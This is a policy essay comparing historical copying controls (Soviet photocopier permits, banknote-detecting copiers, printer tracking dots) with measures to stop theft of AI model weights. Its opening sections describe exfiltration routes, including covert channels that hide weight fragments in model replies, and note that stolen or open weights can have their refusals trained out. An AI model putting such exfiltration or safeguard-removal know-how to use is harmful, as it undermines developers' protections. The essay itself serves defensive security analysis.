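# Controls on copying hardware and whether they prevent unauthorised duplication of AI model weights

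## Model weights as files, and what a control on copying can achieve

A copying control is any rule or mechanism that restricts a machine, port, disk or connection through which someone could make a copy. Governments and companies have placed such controls on photocopiers, printers, audio recorders, disc players and USB ports for decades. AI developers now place them on the computers that hold their models' weights, which are files worth stealing. As with photocopiers and tapes, the question is whether a control reduces the number of unauthorised copies or only moves the copying to another route.

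### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations the model performs and their order, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model's predictions are good. The developer then stores the weights as ordinary files. To run the model, a computer loads the files onto its chips and performs the calculations, and a copy of the files works as well as the original.

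In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND singles out the weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, besides the weights, needs only the model's architecture and computing power. A skilled person might work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The hardware is substantial but within a company's reach. A deployment report titled *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running one of the largest published models on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

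Most of the owner's safeguards are not copied with the weights. A company with a "closed" model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells only the model's answers. Filters on those servers screen requests and replies, and staff can watch for misuse and ban customers. When the AI company Anthropic announced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it warned that stolen weights could give people access "without deployment protections". Refusals that the developer trained into the model are copied with the file, but whoever holds the file can train them out.

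The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with the model, and conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to remove their refusals. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position as these users. Limiting what a model knows may survive theft better than training it to refuse. Some developers have filtered biological-weapons material out of the training data, which leaves less dangerous knowledge to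 unlock, though Casper and colleagues also cite a test on an OpenAI model in which filtering did not work.

Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because the developer has already given the file to everyone. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that. The developer also cannot take the file back. When outsiders found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and people download it more than 3 million times a month. A licence can still set terms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to its open-weight model Kimi K3. A business that ignored this term would be breaking a contract, but it would not have needed to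 steal the file.

### How big the file is

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights at two bytes each make 2 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer drive. The same amount of text would fill about 667 million pages, using the estimate of 3 kilobytes a page (500 words of six characters, counting the space) in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own example, a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, comes to 3.6 terabytes, or 1.2 billion pages.

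However, the number of bytes per weight is a choice. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Willison puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes, and the difference is partly due to the scaling factors that the format also needs. At two bytes per weight, the same model would take 5.6 terabytes and would no longer fit on a 2-terabyte drive. Developers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, so a defender who relies on the file being large has to consider which version a thief would take and how much further the thief could shrink it.

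### How a copy can leave

RAND lists 38 methods of attack on model weights, in nine categories. Most of them concern getting into the systems that hold the weights. Once inside, an attacker has only a few routes for getting a copy out.

- The network. The think tank IAPS, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, separates the main network from the management network, which administrators use to run the machines, and from covert channels. Brown and colleagues model a thief who opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary replies.
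- Removable media, such as a USB drive or a portable disk.
- A stolen disk or server, with the files already on it.
- A partner's data centre. Some developers keep weights on a cloud company's machines or let another organisation run the model on its own premises, so a copy sits behind someone else's locks. RAND counts less secure extra copies among the weak points.
- An insider's account. The insider may act from greed or under threat, may have joined the company in order to steal, or may simply have lost a password to an outsider. The account opens the file, but one of the other routes still has to carry it away.
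- Paper, or a camera pointed at a screen.

The size of the weights makes the last of these impractical. A printer running continuously at 100 pages a minute would need almost 13 years to print 667 million pages. Filming machine-readable patterns on a screen would be faster, but the densest standard QR code holds just under 3 kilobytes, so at 30 codes a second the job would still take more than eight months. IAPS points out that people also can't memorise the weights or pass them on in conversation. Other kinds of trade secret lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques behind AI models, which employees remember and which leak through casual conversation and visible screens.

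The other routes stay open, and the size of the weights hinders some of them much more than others. Size matters most on the network, where a transfer of terabytes takes time and is easier to notice. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second can copy 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes, and stealing the disk itself requires no copying. The common claim that weights are too big to steal quietly therefore applies only to theft over a network, and not to theft by someone who can reach the machine.

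### Six kinds of control

Copying controls differ in what they do to the machine or to the data. The table pairs older examples with the measures that RAND, Anthropic, and Brown and colleagues describe for model weights.

| What the control does | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses the machine or its user | Soviet restrictions on photocopiers; Anthropic's rule that two people must authorise access to weights | Misuse by people who hold the permission |
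| Makes the machine refuse | Colour copiers that reject banknotes; RAND's interfaces that let staff use weights but resist copying them | Any machine or program without the mechanism |
| Makes the machine mark the copy | Printers that mark their pages; the hidden watermarks that Brown and colleagues tested | The copying itself |
| Removes the port | Bans on USB drives in classified networks; RAND's ban on devices near the servers | Every other port |
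| Caps the rate | Anthropic's limit on outbound data | Slow transfers, and exits that the cap does not count |
| Keeps the data encrypted | Scrambled DVDs; confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted outside the chip | Theft of the key, and flaws in the chip |

Only the rate cap becomes more effective as the file gets larger, and the same cap would be useless for a song of a few megabytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method of attack they used. The defender therefore does not have to foresee the method. This bound does not by itself show how long a theft would take, and it covers only traffic that passes through the cap.

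### Reduction, redirection, delay and tracing

A control reduces unauthorised copying if fewer copies are made in total, and redirects it if copying moves to a route the control does not cover. If a control removes *a* copies from its own route and *b* copies reappear elsewhere, the reduction is *a* − *b*. Suppose staff at an office make 100 unauthorised copies a year on USB drives and 20 by email. After a ban on drives, they make 10 on drives and 95 by email. Drive copies have fallen by 90 and email copies have risen by 75, so the total has fallen by 15. An auditor who counted only drive copies would overstate the reduction as 90.

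To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know the total number of copies made with and without the control, and how many were made by other routes. The money, time, skill and risk of arrest involved in copying also matter, because people who switch to a harder, riskier or more expensive route may copy less, and some will give up.

Music copying shows how hard such figures are to get. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, traces how people's methods of copying changed. Until the mid-1990s, friends handed each other tapes and floppy disks. By 1998, cheaper storage, better compression and the spread of the internet had made it faster to copy songs from large collections on central servers. Copyright owners closed many of these servers by sending legal letters. Napster, which appeared in 1999, left the songs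 on users' own computers but kept a central index, which courts ordered it to police. Gnutella, which came after Napster, had no central server or index. The controls redirected copying twice, from the servers to Napster and from Napster to Gnutella, but they may also have reduced it. Napster lost users as its index shrank, and Biddle and colleagues expected small private networks to serve copiers less well than global ones. The paper doesn't give total copies before and after each closure, so the net effect remains unknown.

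A control can also succeed by delaying copying, even if the final number of copies stays the same. Biddle and colleagues said the protection systems of their day held for months to years, though mostly on material that few people wanted. Delay may matter more for weights than for songs, because models become outdated quickly. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so a thief delayed by a year might get a model close to what anyone could download. On a network, delay also gives the defender time to notice the theft and stop it, which reduces the amount copied.

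Tracing means identifying the source of a copy once it is found. Brown and colleagues designed a watermark that writes a timestamp into one layer of the model, which could narrow down when a recovered copy was stolen. They judged that it needed few resources and was reasonably robust, and considered it the most promising of the three defences they studied. It works only if somebody recovers the copy, so investigators would have nothing to examine if a government stole a model and ran it in its own data centre. Marks that differ from copy to copy have a further weakness. Biddle and colleagues described how a person with several copies of a piece of music or a film can average them and blur the mark.

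Counting known thefts of model weights hardly helps to show whether a control works. RAND knew in 2024 of one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and the experts it interviewed said that victims never disclose most operations by the best-resourced states. A year without a known theft could mean that the control worked, that nobody noticed a theft, or that nobody tried. Evaluators therefore have to judge a control by the resources an attacker needs, which they measure by having people attack the system on purpose.

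### The first-copy problem

A control on copying model weights fails if even one attempt succeeds, because whoever holds that copy can make a thousand more without going near the owner's machines. By contrast, a counterfeiter has to print every banknote, so a copier that blocks 99 attempts in 100 prevents about 99 percent of the forgeries attempted on it. If each attempt to copy the weights has a chance *p* of success and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent and 100 attempts, that is 63 percent, so the control is more likely than not to fail. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker, but the calculation shows why a high blocking rate gives little assurance.

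Biddle and colleagues argued that some fraction of users, perhaps only experts, will defeat any copy prevention, and that everyone else can then copy from them. They called the worst designs "break-once, break everywhere" because a method that defeats one player defeats all of them. Their prime example was the scrambling on DVDs. The code that undid it spread across websites and newsgroups, and was even printed on T-shirts.

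They limited the argument to objects held by thousands or millions of anonymous people, and excluded military and industrial secrets. A closed model's weights count as such a secret until they leak. In the formula, *n* can stand for the number of holders. With a million holders, each with a one in 100,000 chance of leaking, a leak is all but certain. With ten storage sites and a 1 percent chance at each, the chance of a leak is just under 10 percent. Keeping few copies, in few places, with few people allowed near them, is therefore itself a control on copying, and RAND treats centralising copies as a precondition for many of the other controls.

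After a leak, model weights can spread much as a song does, although few people own the hardware to run them. Many people could still use the model, because one operator with enough chips can serve users who never hold the file. Seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 when Willison wrote about the release of its weights. Reputable hosts would presumably refuse to run a stolen model, but a state that wanted the model for its own use would not need an outside host or more than one copy.

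## Soviet and Hungarian restrictions on photocopiers and typewriters

In the Soviet Union and its allied states, censors decided what printers could print. From the 1950s, people who wanted to read banned writing copied it themselves, and Russians called the result samizdat, or "self-publishing". The authorities also controlled typewriters and photocopiers. Decades before photocopiers arrived, they were collecting type samples from typewriters so that the police could trace a typed page. They required signed permission for each photocopying job.

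*Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”* (Mikoyan, 2001) is an insider's account of the Soviet system. Sergo Mikoyan edited the magazine *Latin America* at a Moscow research institute, and his father, Anastas, was a prominent Soviet statesman. Sergo wrote the account for a conference on the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, more than ten years after the controls had ended.

### Tracing a page to a typewriter

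Offices and shops had to give the local branch of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, a sheet typed on every machine they had. Each typewriter's letters wear and slip out of line differently, so an examiner could match a seized page to a sheet on file. This helped the police find the typist afterwards. It did not physically prevent anyone from typing, though fear of being traced presumably deterred some people. Some modern colour printers mark their pages deliberately, whereas a typewriter's marks were accidental and the police had to collect samples of them in advance.

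Mikoyan describes a case at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, where the KGB traced an illegal journal advocating "socialism with a human face" to a typewriter that belonged to the director's secretary. She had let her son-in-law use it. Only a few dozen copies existed, but five or six young people went to jail for a year, and the director fired the secretary. The KGB could identify only the machine from the type, and still had to find out who had used it.

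Mikoyan does not say how many journals the KGB failed to trace. Jury, in *Networking before the internet*, argues the opposite, that typewriters were hard to trace because a single make, Underwood, had a monopoly in the Soviet Union. Both could be right, because searching the whole register would have been very slow with so many similar machines, but comparing a page with the samples from one suspected office would not. The register also had gaps. Mikoyan had a typewriter at home that an East German factory had given to his father, and it was the only one he knew of that the KGB could not trace.

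### Permission to photocopy

A photocopier can copy documents without a typist, and Mikoyan calls its arrival a nightmare for the KGB. The KGB could not stop institutes from importing the machines, so the state regulated their use, largely through offices that already existed. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) traces these offices to 1948 instructions that required every enterprise to have a secret unit in direct contact with the security police. The units later became known as First Departments. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina) reports finding them in bread and sewing factories as well as in defence plants.

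Anyone who wanted to use an office copier had to fill in a stack of forms assuring the First Department that the documents contained nothing secret. At Mikoyan's institute, the director or his deputy also had to give written permission. Before national holidays, when the building would be empty, the First Department covered each copier and sealed it so that any sheet coming out would break the seal. Staff checked the seals after the holiday.

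The system depended on the people who ran the machines, and some of them took bribes. Customers paid staff in the institute's printing section to copy works by the philosopher Berdyaev and poems by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky. Mikoyan writes that when the director heard of such cases, he issued strict orders against them, which only raised the size of the bribes. The larger bribes may have deterred some customers, but Mikoyan does not say whether the number of illicit jobs fell. He does say that the section never copied anything politically dangerous, so his account shows only that fairly harmless texts got through. Staff who would copy poems for money might well have refused to copy a dissident journal.

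The KGB tested the printing offices by sending operatives to try to get in without a pass. In many cases they managed to use the machines, and their superiors then reproached the office for its lack of vigilance. These tests are better evidence than the bribes that the controls were weak, because the KGB was looking for failures. But Mikoyan doesn't say how many visits there were, and a trained operative may have talked his way past a clerk more easily than a nervous student would.

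Siddiqi independently confirms the forms and describes the seals, but only Mikoyan reports the bribes and the test visits. Mikoyan was also unusually privileged, since the institute eventually let him sign his own copying permissions and a senior censor made exceptions for him out of respect for the family name. His claim that people in most institutions could almost always get round the restrictions may therefore be exaggerated. He also says that the KGB's Fifth Directorate, responsible for ideology, helped to impose the photocopier rules in the early 1960s. According to Lezina, the Fifth Directorate of the 1950s dealt with industrial counterintelligence and merged into another directorate in February 1960, so Mikoyan has probably misremembered the date or the department.

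### Where the copying went

Most samizdat was produced on typewriters. *How and Why Did the Focus of Samizdat Shift*, an essay from Museum Studies Abroad, attributes this to the strict control of copiers. A typist could make several copies at once by putting carbon paper between thin sheets. Gateway to Russia's *Samizdat* gives the limit as about five clear copies by typewriter and three by hand. At that limit, producing the few dozen copies of the journal in Mikoyan's story would have meant typing the whole text at least half a dozen times.

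By a rough calculation, typing copies of a text takes 20 times as long as photocopying it. If a typist needs ten minutes a page, a 100-page text takes almost 17 hours and yields five copies, or three hours and 20 minutes per copy. A photocopier running at ten pages a minute would make each copy in ten minutes. The typist also risks being caught while typing, because the machine is noisy and the banned text is on the desk.

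Readers shared the work of copying. In an interview with Triple Canopy, the scholar Ann Komaromi describes how readers of the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a Moscow periodical that ran from 1968 to 1983, retyped issues to meet demand. If everyone who received a copy had typed five more, one typescript would have led to 125 new copies in the third round. Most readers presumably made no copies, but the police had no central press to raid. Retyping also produced a fresh, legible page each time, although some readers edited the text before passing it on. Readers could get around the controls this way only because a book is short enough to retype, whereas a large model's weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages, far too many for anyone to type.

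Other copies came from photographs and duplicating machines. The Project for the Study of Dissidence and Samizdat, at the University of Toronto, sorts underground periodicals by medium. Its categories include *typescript*, *mimeograph of typescript* (copies run off from a stencil) and *microfilm (printout) of typescript*. The microfilm category implies that somebody photographed typed pages and printed them from the film, perhaps to make more copies or to get the text across a border on a small roll. Photocopied samizdat also circulated in the 1970s, according to Gateway to Russia, so some copies came from the kind of machine the state was guarding.

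Books printed abroad were another source. Soviet customs officers let fiction through, but they could hold political and economic books for several days while they checked them against lists of forbidden publications. Golovskoy's *Is There Censorship in the Soviet Union?* retells the story of Andrei Sokolov, a senior official in charge of censoring foreign publications. His job gave him a stock of banned books, which he had orders to destroy but sold on the black market instead.

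The Wende Museum's *Samizdat and Surveillance* describes Soviet Jewish journals made by hand in hidden workshops. Their makers built wider networks of helpers to avoid the KGB, and the heavy police presence in the big cities pushed samizdat into the countryside. The museum concludes that this gave the texts a wider reach, which is plausible, but it offers no circulation figures for before and after.

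There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much samizdat each method produced. The Toronto database shows that people used typewriters, stencils and film, but it lists titles, not numbers of copies. A title may have existed in five copies or, after enough retyping, in hundreds.

### Hungary and Romania

Hungary controlled photocopiers mainly by keeping them scarce. According to the Hungarian weekly HVG, ordinary citizens in the early 1980s had access to fewer than a dozen, all in the national libraries. The libraries copied only items from their own collections. Staff examined each item, the machine's operator examined it again before copying it, and nobody could get more than ten copies at a time without the library director's permission. When the head of the Library of Parliament tried in 1983 to get one modern copier for each of the larger libraries, a senior Interior Ministry official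 reprimanded him and spoke of risks to state security.

A 1984 ministerial directive then put photocopiers under the same rules as printing presses, covering their manufacture, distribution and repair. Company directors had to store them securely and keep their use open to audit, and the police could check. The supply still grew. In 1985 the Soros Foundation, a private charity, and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences began helping institutions buy copiers at wholesale prices. That year 376 institutions applied and 113 succeeded, which added 120 machines. Others could buy one from the state import agency at double the price.

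Romania concentrated on typewriters. In 1950 it ordered owners to register typewriters and duplicators with the police, as recorded in a CIA report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring owners of Typewriters* (1950). A new decree took effect on 28 April 1983. Its stated purpose, according to *The Last Page in the Typewriter* in *Time*, was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) also lists new restrictions on copying machines.

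A file of type samples becomes unreliable if the type changes, and the Romanian rules addressed this weakness. *Birth and Death in Romania* (Câmpeanu, 1986), an article its author smuggled out of the country, reports that owners had to take their typewriters to the police every year to show that the keys had not been tampered with. Owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, and shops did not sell them, according to *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (Associated Press, 2014). These restrictions made it harder for Romanians who wanted to copy banned texts to find a machine.

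Samizdat was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International, in *The underground press in communist Romania*, mentions the typewriter register but attributes the difference to the political police, which it calls the most repressive of all. Because Romania had both the register and harsher police, the comparison can't show how much the register alone reduced samizdat.

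### The cost to permitted work

The rules also restricted legitimate copying. Mikoyan says the permissions hindered researchers and many officials, and the physicist Vladimir Fridkin lost his copier. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History: Vladimir Fridkin* (2015), he recalls building a dry copier in 1953 and taking it to the Institute of Crystallography in Moscow. The institute displayed foreign journals for a week at a time, and colleagues came to his room to copy articles because ordinary photographic copying was very slow. Then a woman from the office responsible for secret work told him to give up the machine. She feared that dissidents might use it to copy forbidden manuscripts while he was out, though she did not accuse anyone of having misused it. The institute scrapped the copier.

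Siddiqi describes paperwork that had little to do with protecting secrets. In 1969, a group of engineers returned from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the ordinary typing pool typed. The engineers did not know that a recent order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The First Department told them to write out the whole report again by hand so that the secret typing pool could retype it. After the head of the enterprise intervened, the department accepted a stamp on the back of every page instead. By Lezina's count, the national instructions on secrecy grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987.

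### How the controls ended

Soviet offices stopped sealing their copiers in the late 1980s, during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Desktop computers had arrived by then, but First Departments had gone on sealing copiers and printers while ignoring the computers, because a computer neither used nor produced paper. Anyone with a floppy disk could presumably have copied a text and taken it away without breaking a seal.

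The Soviet Union loosened its remaining controls unevenly. In September 1988 an American firm agreed to open copying and printing shops with Soviet partners (Los Angeles Times, *Deal Made For Soviet Print Shops*). But a list of restricted activities for the new private cooperatives still included making copying equipment (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*). In March 1989 a Canadian company and a Soviet publisher opened a fast-print shop in Moscow. Until then, owning a photocopier had required a special government licence. A manager said that a rush printing job in the city took about four weeks, while the shop promised to finish jobs in two days without a censor's stamp (Los Angeles Times, *Moscow Print Shop Is Latest Beneficiary of Soviet Glasnost*).

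The manager credited Gorbachev's political and economic reforms for the change. The government wanted a modern economy and had become less afraid of what people might print. It could have had these reasons for ending the controls even if they worked, so their end is little evidence of how effective they had been.

### How much copying the controls prevented

The controls almost certainly reduced copying. Typing took many times longer than photocopying, people could be jailed if their typewriter was traced, and some who would have photocopied a text were surely unwilling to spend 17 hours typing it. The controls did not suppress the texts, because one surviving copy and one willing typist were enough to start copying again. A government worried about mass circulation may have considered it a success to keep a journal to a few dozen copies, but a government trying to keep a secret would have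 failed if even one person read it.

It is unknown how much the restrictions reduced unauthorised copying, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show it. Samizdat typists were at work before photocopiers reached Soviet offices, so the restrictions mostly kept people on typewriters rather than pushing them back from copiers. Soviet citizens were never able to photocopy freely while they still needed samizdat. When the restrictions ended, censorship was also collapsing, which was removing the reason to copy in secret.

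A useful comparison would need two places with similar censorship and policing but different access to copiers. Hungary came close to providing one in 1985, when 113 institutions got help to buy a machine and 263 other applicants did not. Counting the underground texts circulating around each group before and after that help might have shown what access to a photocopier changed. But the successful applicants may have differed from the rest, and some of the others could have paid double for a machine anyway.

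## Colour copiers and printers that refuse banknotes or mark their pages

Soviet offices relied on clerks, forms and paper seals to control their photocopiers. In the 1990s, manufacturers began building two controls into colour copiers and printers. One makes the machine recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. The other prints a nearly invisible code on every page, which police can use to find the machine that printed it. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, explains that central banks wanted both controls because colour printing was spreading from specialist firms to small businesses and homes.

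### How a machine recognises a banknote

In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a study group on counterfeiting with colour copiers and scanners. In a letter to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, its chairman, Armand (1995), described two ways for a copier to recognise a banknote. The first relied on a printed mark, developed by the Japanese company Omron, that the group expected new copiers to detect from August 1996. The second relied on a special fibre in the banknote paper, which a copier could sense with microwaves. The group wanted copiers to have both detectors, because a counterfeiter working by trial and error would struggle to defeat two very different systems. The Japanese manufacturers, who then made all the world's colour copiers, resisted the microwave detector.

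Omron's mark is probably the pattern now called the EURion constellation, five small circles repeated across the note at different angles. Markus Kuhn, a security researcher, spotted it on a 10-euro note in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that refused to copy money. Some copiers refuse a page with just five such circles on it. Armand had warned in the summary that people might get round the mark once they knew its purpose, and Kuhn's discovery made that purpose public.

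Personal computers needed a different control. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. A group of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities developed it. The system had appeared in the image editor Photoshop CS in October 2003, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Experiments by Steven Murdoch and others showed that this software detects a digital watermark hidden in the note's design rather than the five circles.

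The central banks had limited aims for both systems. Armand expected the copier detectors to stop "casual" counterfeiting. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential US draft apparently written in 2003, describes the computer system as a way to make counterfeiting on a PC slower, costlier and easier to notice.

### How a printer marks its pages

The code consists of yellow dots about a tenth of a millimetre wide, which are hard to see on white paper but show up under blue light. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, decoded one version in 2005 and announced the result in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. The dots in that version recorded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number.

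That version came from Xerox's DocuColor printers. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. One row and one column are used to check for errors. Each of the other 14 columns holds a seven-digit binary number, with a dot for a one and a gap for a zero, so the grid can store 98 bits. For example, a column with dots only in the rows worth 32 and 16 stands for 48. The grid repeats over the whole page, so an investigator can read it from a scrap.

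Police in the 1990s needed the manufacturers' help to trace a forged banknote. They scanned the note, and software from the Japanese manufacturers' association identified the company that had made the copier. The company then identified the individual machine from its records. By 1998 some 23 countries were receiving the software. Once a printer had been identified, Dutch police traced it through the chain of sellers, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints*.

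### Voluntary agreements

The manufacturers built in both controls by agreement with central banks and governments, apparently without being legally required to. According to Armand's summary, Omron developed the copier mark for the Japanese manufacturers' association, and the association developed the tracing system, both voluntarily. Companies adopted the computer system voluntarily too, according to the Bank for International Settlements. *Printer watermark obfuscation*, a 2014 conference paper, states that no law or regulation requires the dots. Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper* that Japan's government was the first to require them, but does not name a law.

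The manufacturers had reasons to volunteer. Armand's committee thought that governments might eventually have to ban imports of copiers and scanners without adequate protection. *ACD Steering Committee Meeting* (Ferguson, 1995), a set of minutes, records a proposal that each country look into legislation. Governments were also customers, and a 1998 US solicitation, quoted in *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004), required a tracing system in any colour printer in case the recognition system failed or somebody got round it. Anzuoni reports that, according to industry insiders, US officials told manufacturers that printers without a traceable mark could be hard to sell in the US.

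In 2004 the European Central Bank also pressed for EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers to build in the computer system, as The Irish Times reported in *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The European Central Bank's (2025) description of the system mentions no such requirement.

Some machines lack one control or both. The dots come from colour laser printers and copiers, and a black-and-white printer has no yellow ink to print them. EFF tested almost 200 colour laser models from 20 manufacturers. The Recycler's *Digital rights group investigates colour dots on pages* reports that only OKI and Samsung had no models with dots, though a few dozen models from other companies showed none either. Those models may use another mark, and EFF now advises people to assume that all recent colour laser printers are traceable. The draft statement says every major inkjet manufacturer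 was working with the central banks on the computer system, which does not track users.

It is harder to establish which machines and programs refuse banknotes. The central banks asked Adobe, which makes Photoshop, not to publicise the feature, and according to the US draft, officials do not disclose which companies take part. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of scanners, printers and programs have the feature, but a counterfeiter needs only one set of equipment without it.

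### What happened to counterfeiting

The share of counterfeit US money made with digital equipment rose from almost nothing to more than half. The figures below come mainly from the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. They appear in the National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006), the US government's *Deterrence Fact Sheet*, the Journal of Accountancy's *Technology Boosts Counterfeit Circulation* (2007) and Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

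| Year | Share made digitally | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Under 1% | Counterfeit notes detected in the US | National Academies |
| 2002 | Nearly 40% | Counterfeit notes detected in the US | *Deterrence Fact Sheet* |
| 2005 | 54% | Counterfeit notes detected in the US | National Academies |
| Fiscal 2006 | About 54% | $62 million seized | Journal of Accountancy |
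| Fiscal 2013 | Nearly 60% | $88.7 million recovered in the US | Nextgov |

Most of the rise in the digital share came before October 2003, when the new $20 became the first US note to carry the five circles. A copier that checked for the circles would not have refused earlier US notes, so that part of the rise is little evidence of whether refusal works. The digital share grew more slowly after 2003, as one would expect if refusal had some effect. But many would-be counterfeiters already had a scanner and a printer by then, so growth might have slowed anyway.

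Seizures of counterfeit money rose after the marked notes arrived, reaching $62 million in fiscal 2006. That was 69 percent more than in 2003, so the 2003 figure was about $37 million. If 40 to 54 percent of the 2003 total was digital, seizures of digital counterfeits rose from between $15 million and $20 million to about $33 million in three years. They might have risen further without the controls, and they also depend on how hard the police look for counterfeits.

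Figures over a longer period are even harder to interpret. In 1991, before either control existed, counterfeiters passed $17.1 million to the American public, according to the National Academies' *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). In fiscal 2023 they passed $102 million. Neither figure allows for inflation or growth in the amount of cash. A US study summarised by CashEssentials estimates that one note in 80,000 in domestic circulation is counterfeit, well below earlier estimates. It attributes the decline to more secure banknotes and better public knowledge of their features. The machine-readable marks arrived on redesigned notes with other new features, so the decline cannot be credited to the marks alone.

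There is some evidence that counterfeiters used methods the controls did not cover, but little evidence that the controls caused this. In 1995, before any copier had Omron's detector, Armand already considered scanners linked to computers a potentially greater threat than copiers. The digital share in the table combines different machines, so it cannot show whether people switched from copiers to inkjets. Older notes were another gap, since the $100 note had no circles until the 2009 series and a counterfeiter could presumably scan an old one. Nextgov describes a woman who scrubbed the ink off $5 notes with degreaser and a toothbrush, then printed them as $50s and $100s on a Hewlett-Packard printer. She pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 over two years.

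The controls never covered professional printing. In 2005, nearly 35 percent of counterfeit US notes worldwide were produced digitally, and the rest were made by other methods. Cronin (2005) reported a warning from Europol, the EU police agency, that some gangs forging euros had hired professional printers. More recently, customs and police operations in Europe have mostly seized "movie money", which resembles real currency but has an altered design, according to World Border Congress' *Millions in counterfeit cash seized in major international haul*. Most of the networks behind it operate outside the EU, mainly in Asia. The altered design could leave out the marks that machines detect, but it may also help sellers claim that the notes are only props.

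In the United States, the $20 note had the circles years before the $100, so an investigator could compare how the number of digital forgeries of each changed after 2003. If forgeries of the $20 fell while those of the $100 rose by as much, counterfeiters had probably just switched notes. The other new features on the $20 would complicate the comparison. Refusal probably reduced casual counterfeiting somewhat, because a person who tries it on impulse may well give up when the machine stops, but the published totals do not show by how much.

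### What the Dresden researchers decoded

Tracing has received closer technical study than refusal. In 2018 Timo Richter, Stephan Escher and two colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden analysed 1,286 pages from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. According to the university's summary, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), part of the sample came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so some of the printers were old. The team found dots on pages from most of the printers, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots*.

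The researchers distinguished four patterns, which store 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) calls all four previously undiscovered, but the DocuColor grid also holds 98 bits, so one may be the pattern EFF had already decoded. The team also released free software that reads the dots and can hide them by printing extra ones.

The software does not work for every printer. Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, tried it on pages from two Xerox machines. It found nothing, although ultraviolet light had revealed dots on at least one of the pages. Xerox may have changed its code, or the researchers may never have had a sample from those models. Someone who relied on the software to stay anonymous could be identified through a code it does not recognise.

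### The Reality Winner case

Reality Winner was a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). At work in 2017, she printed a secret report on Russian hacking, which she then mailed to The Intercept, a news website. On 30 May The Intercept sent the NSA scanned images of the pages and asked it to confirm that the report was genuine. The Intercept published the story on 5 June, and the Justice Department announced Winner's arrest a few hours later.

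The published scans included the yellow dots. Errata Security, a security company, decoded them and showed when and on which device the document was printed. Sophos News (2018) suggests that the dots may have been one of many clues that led to her arrest. TU Dresden repeats reports that they led to her identification and conviction.

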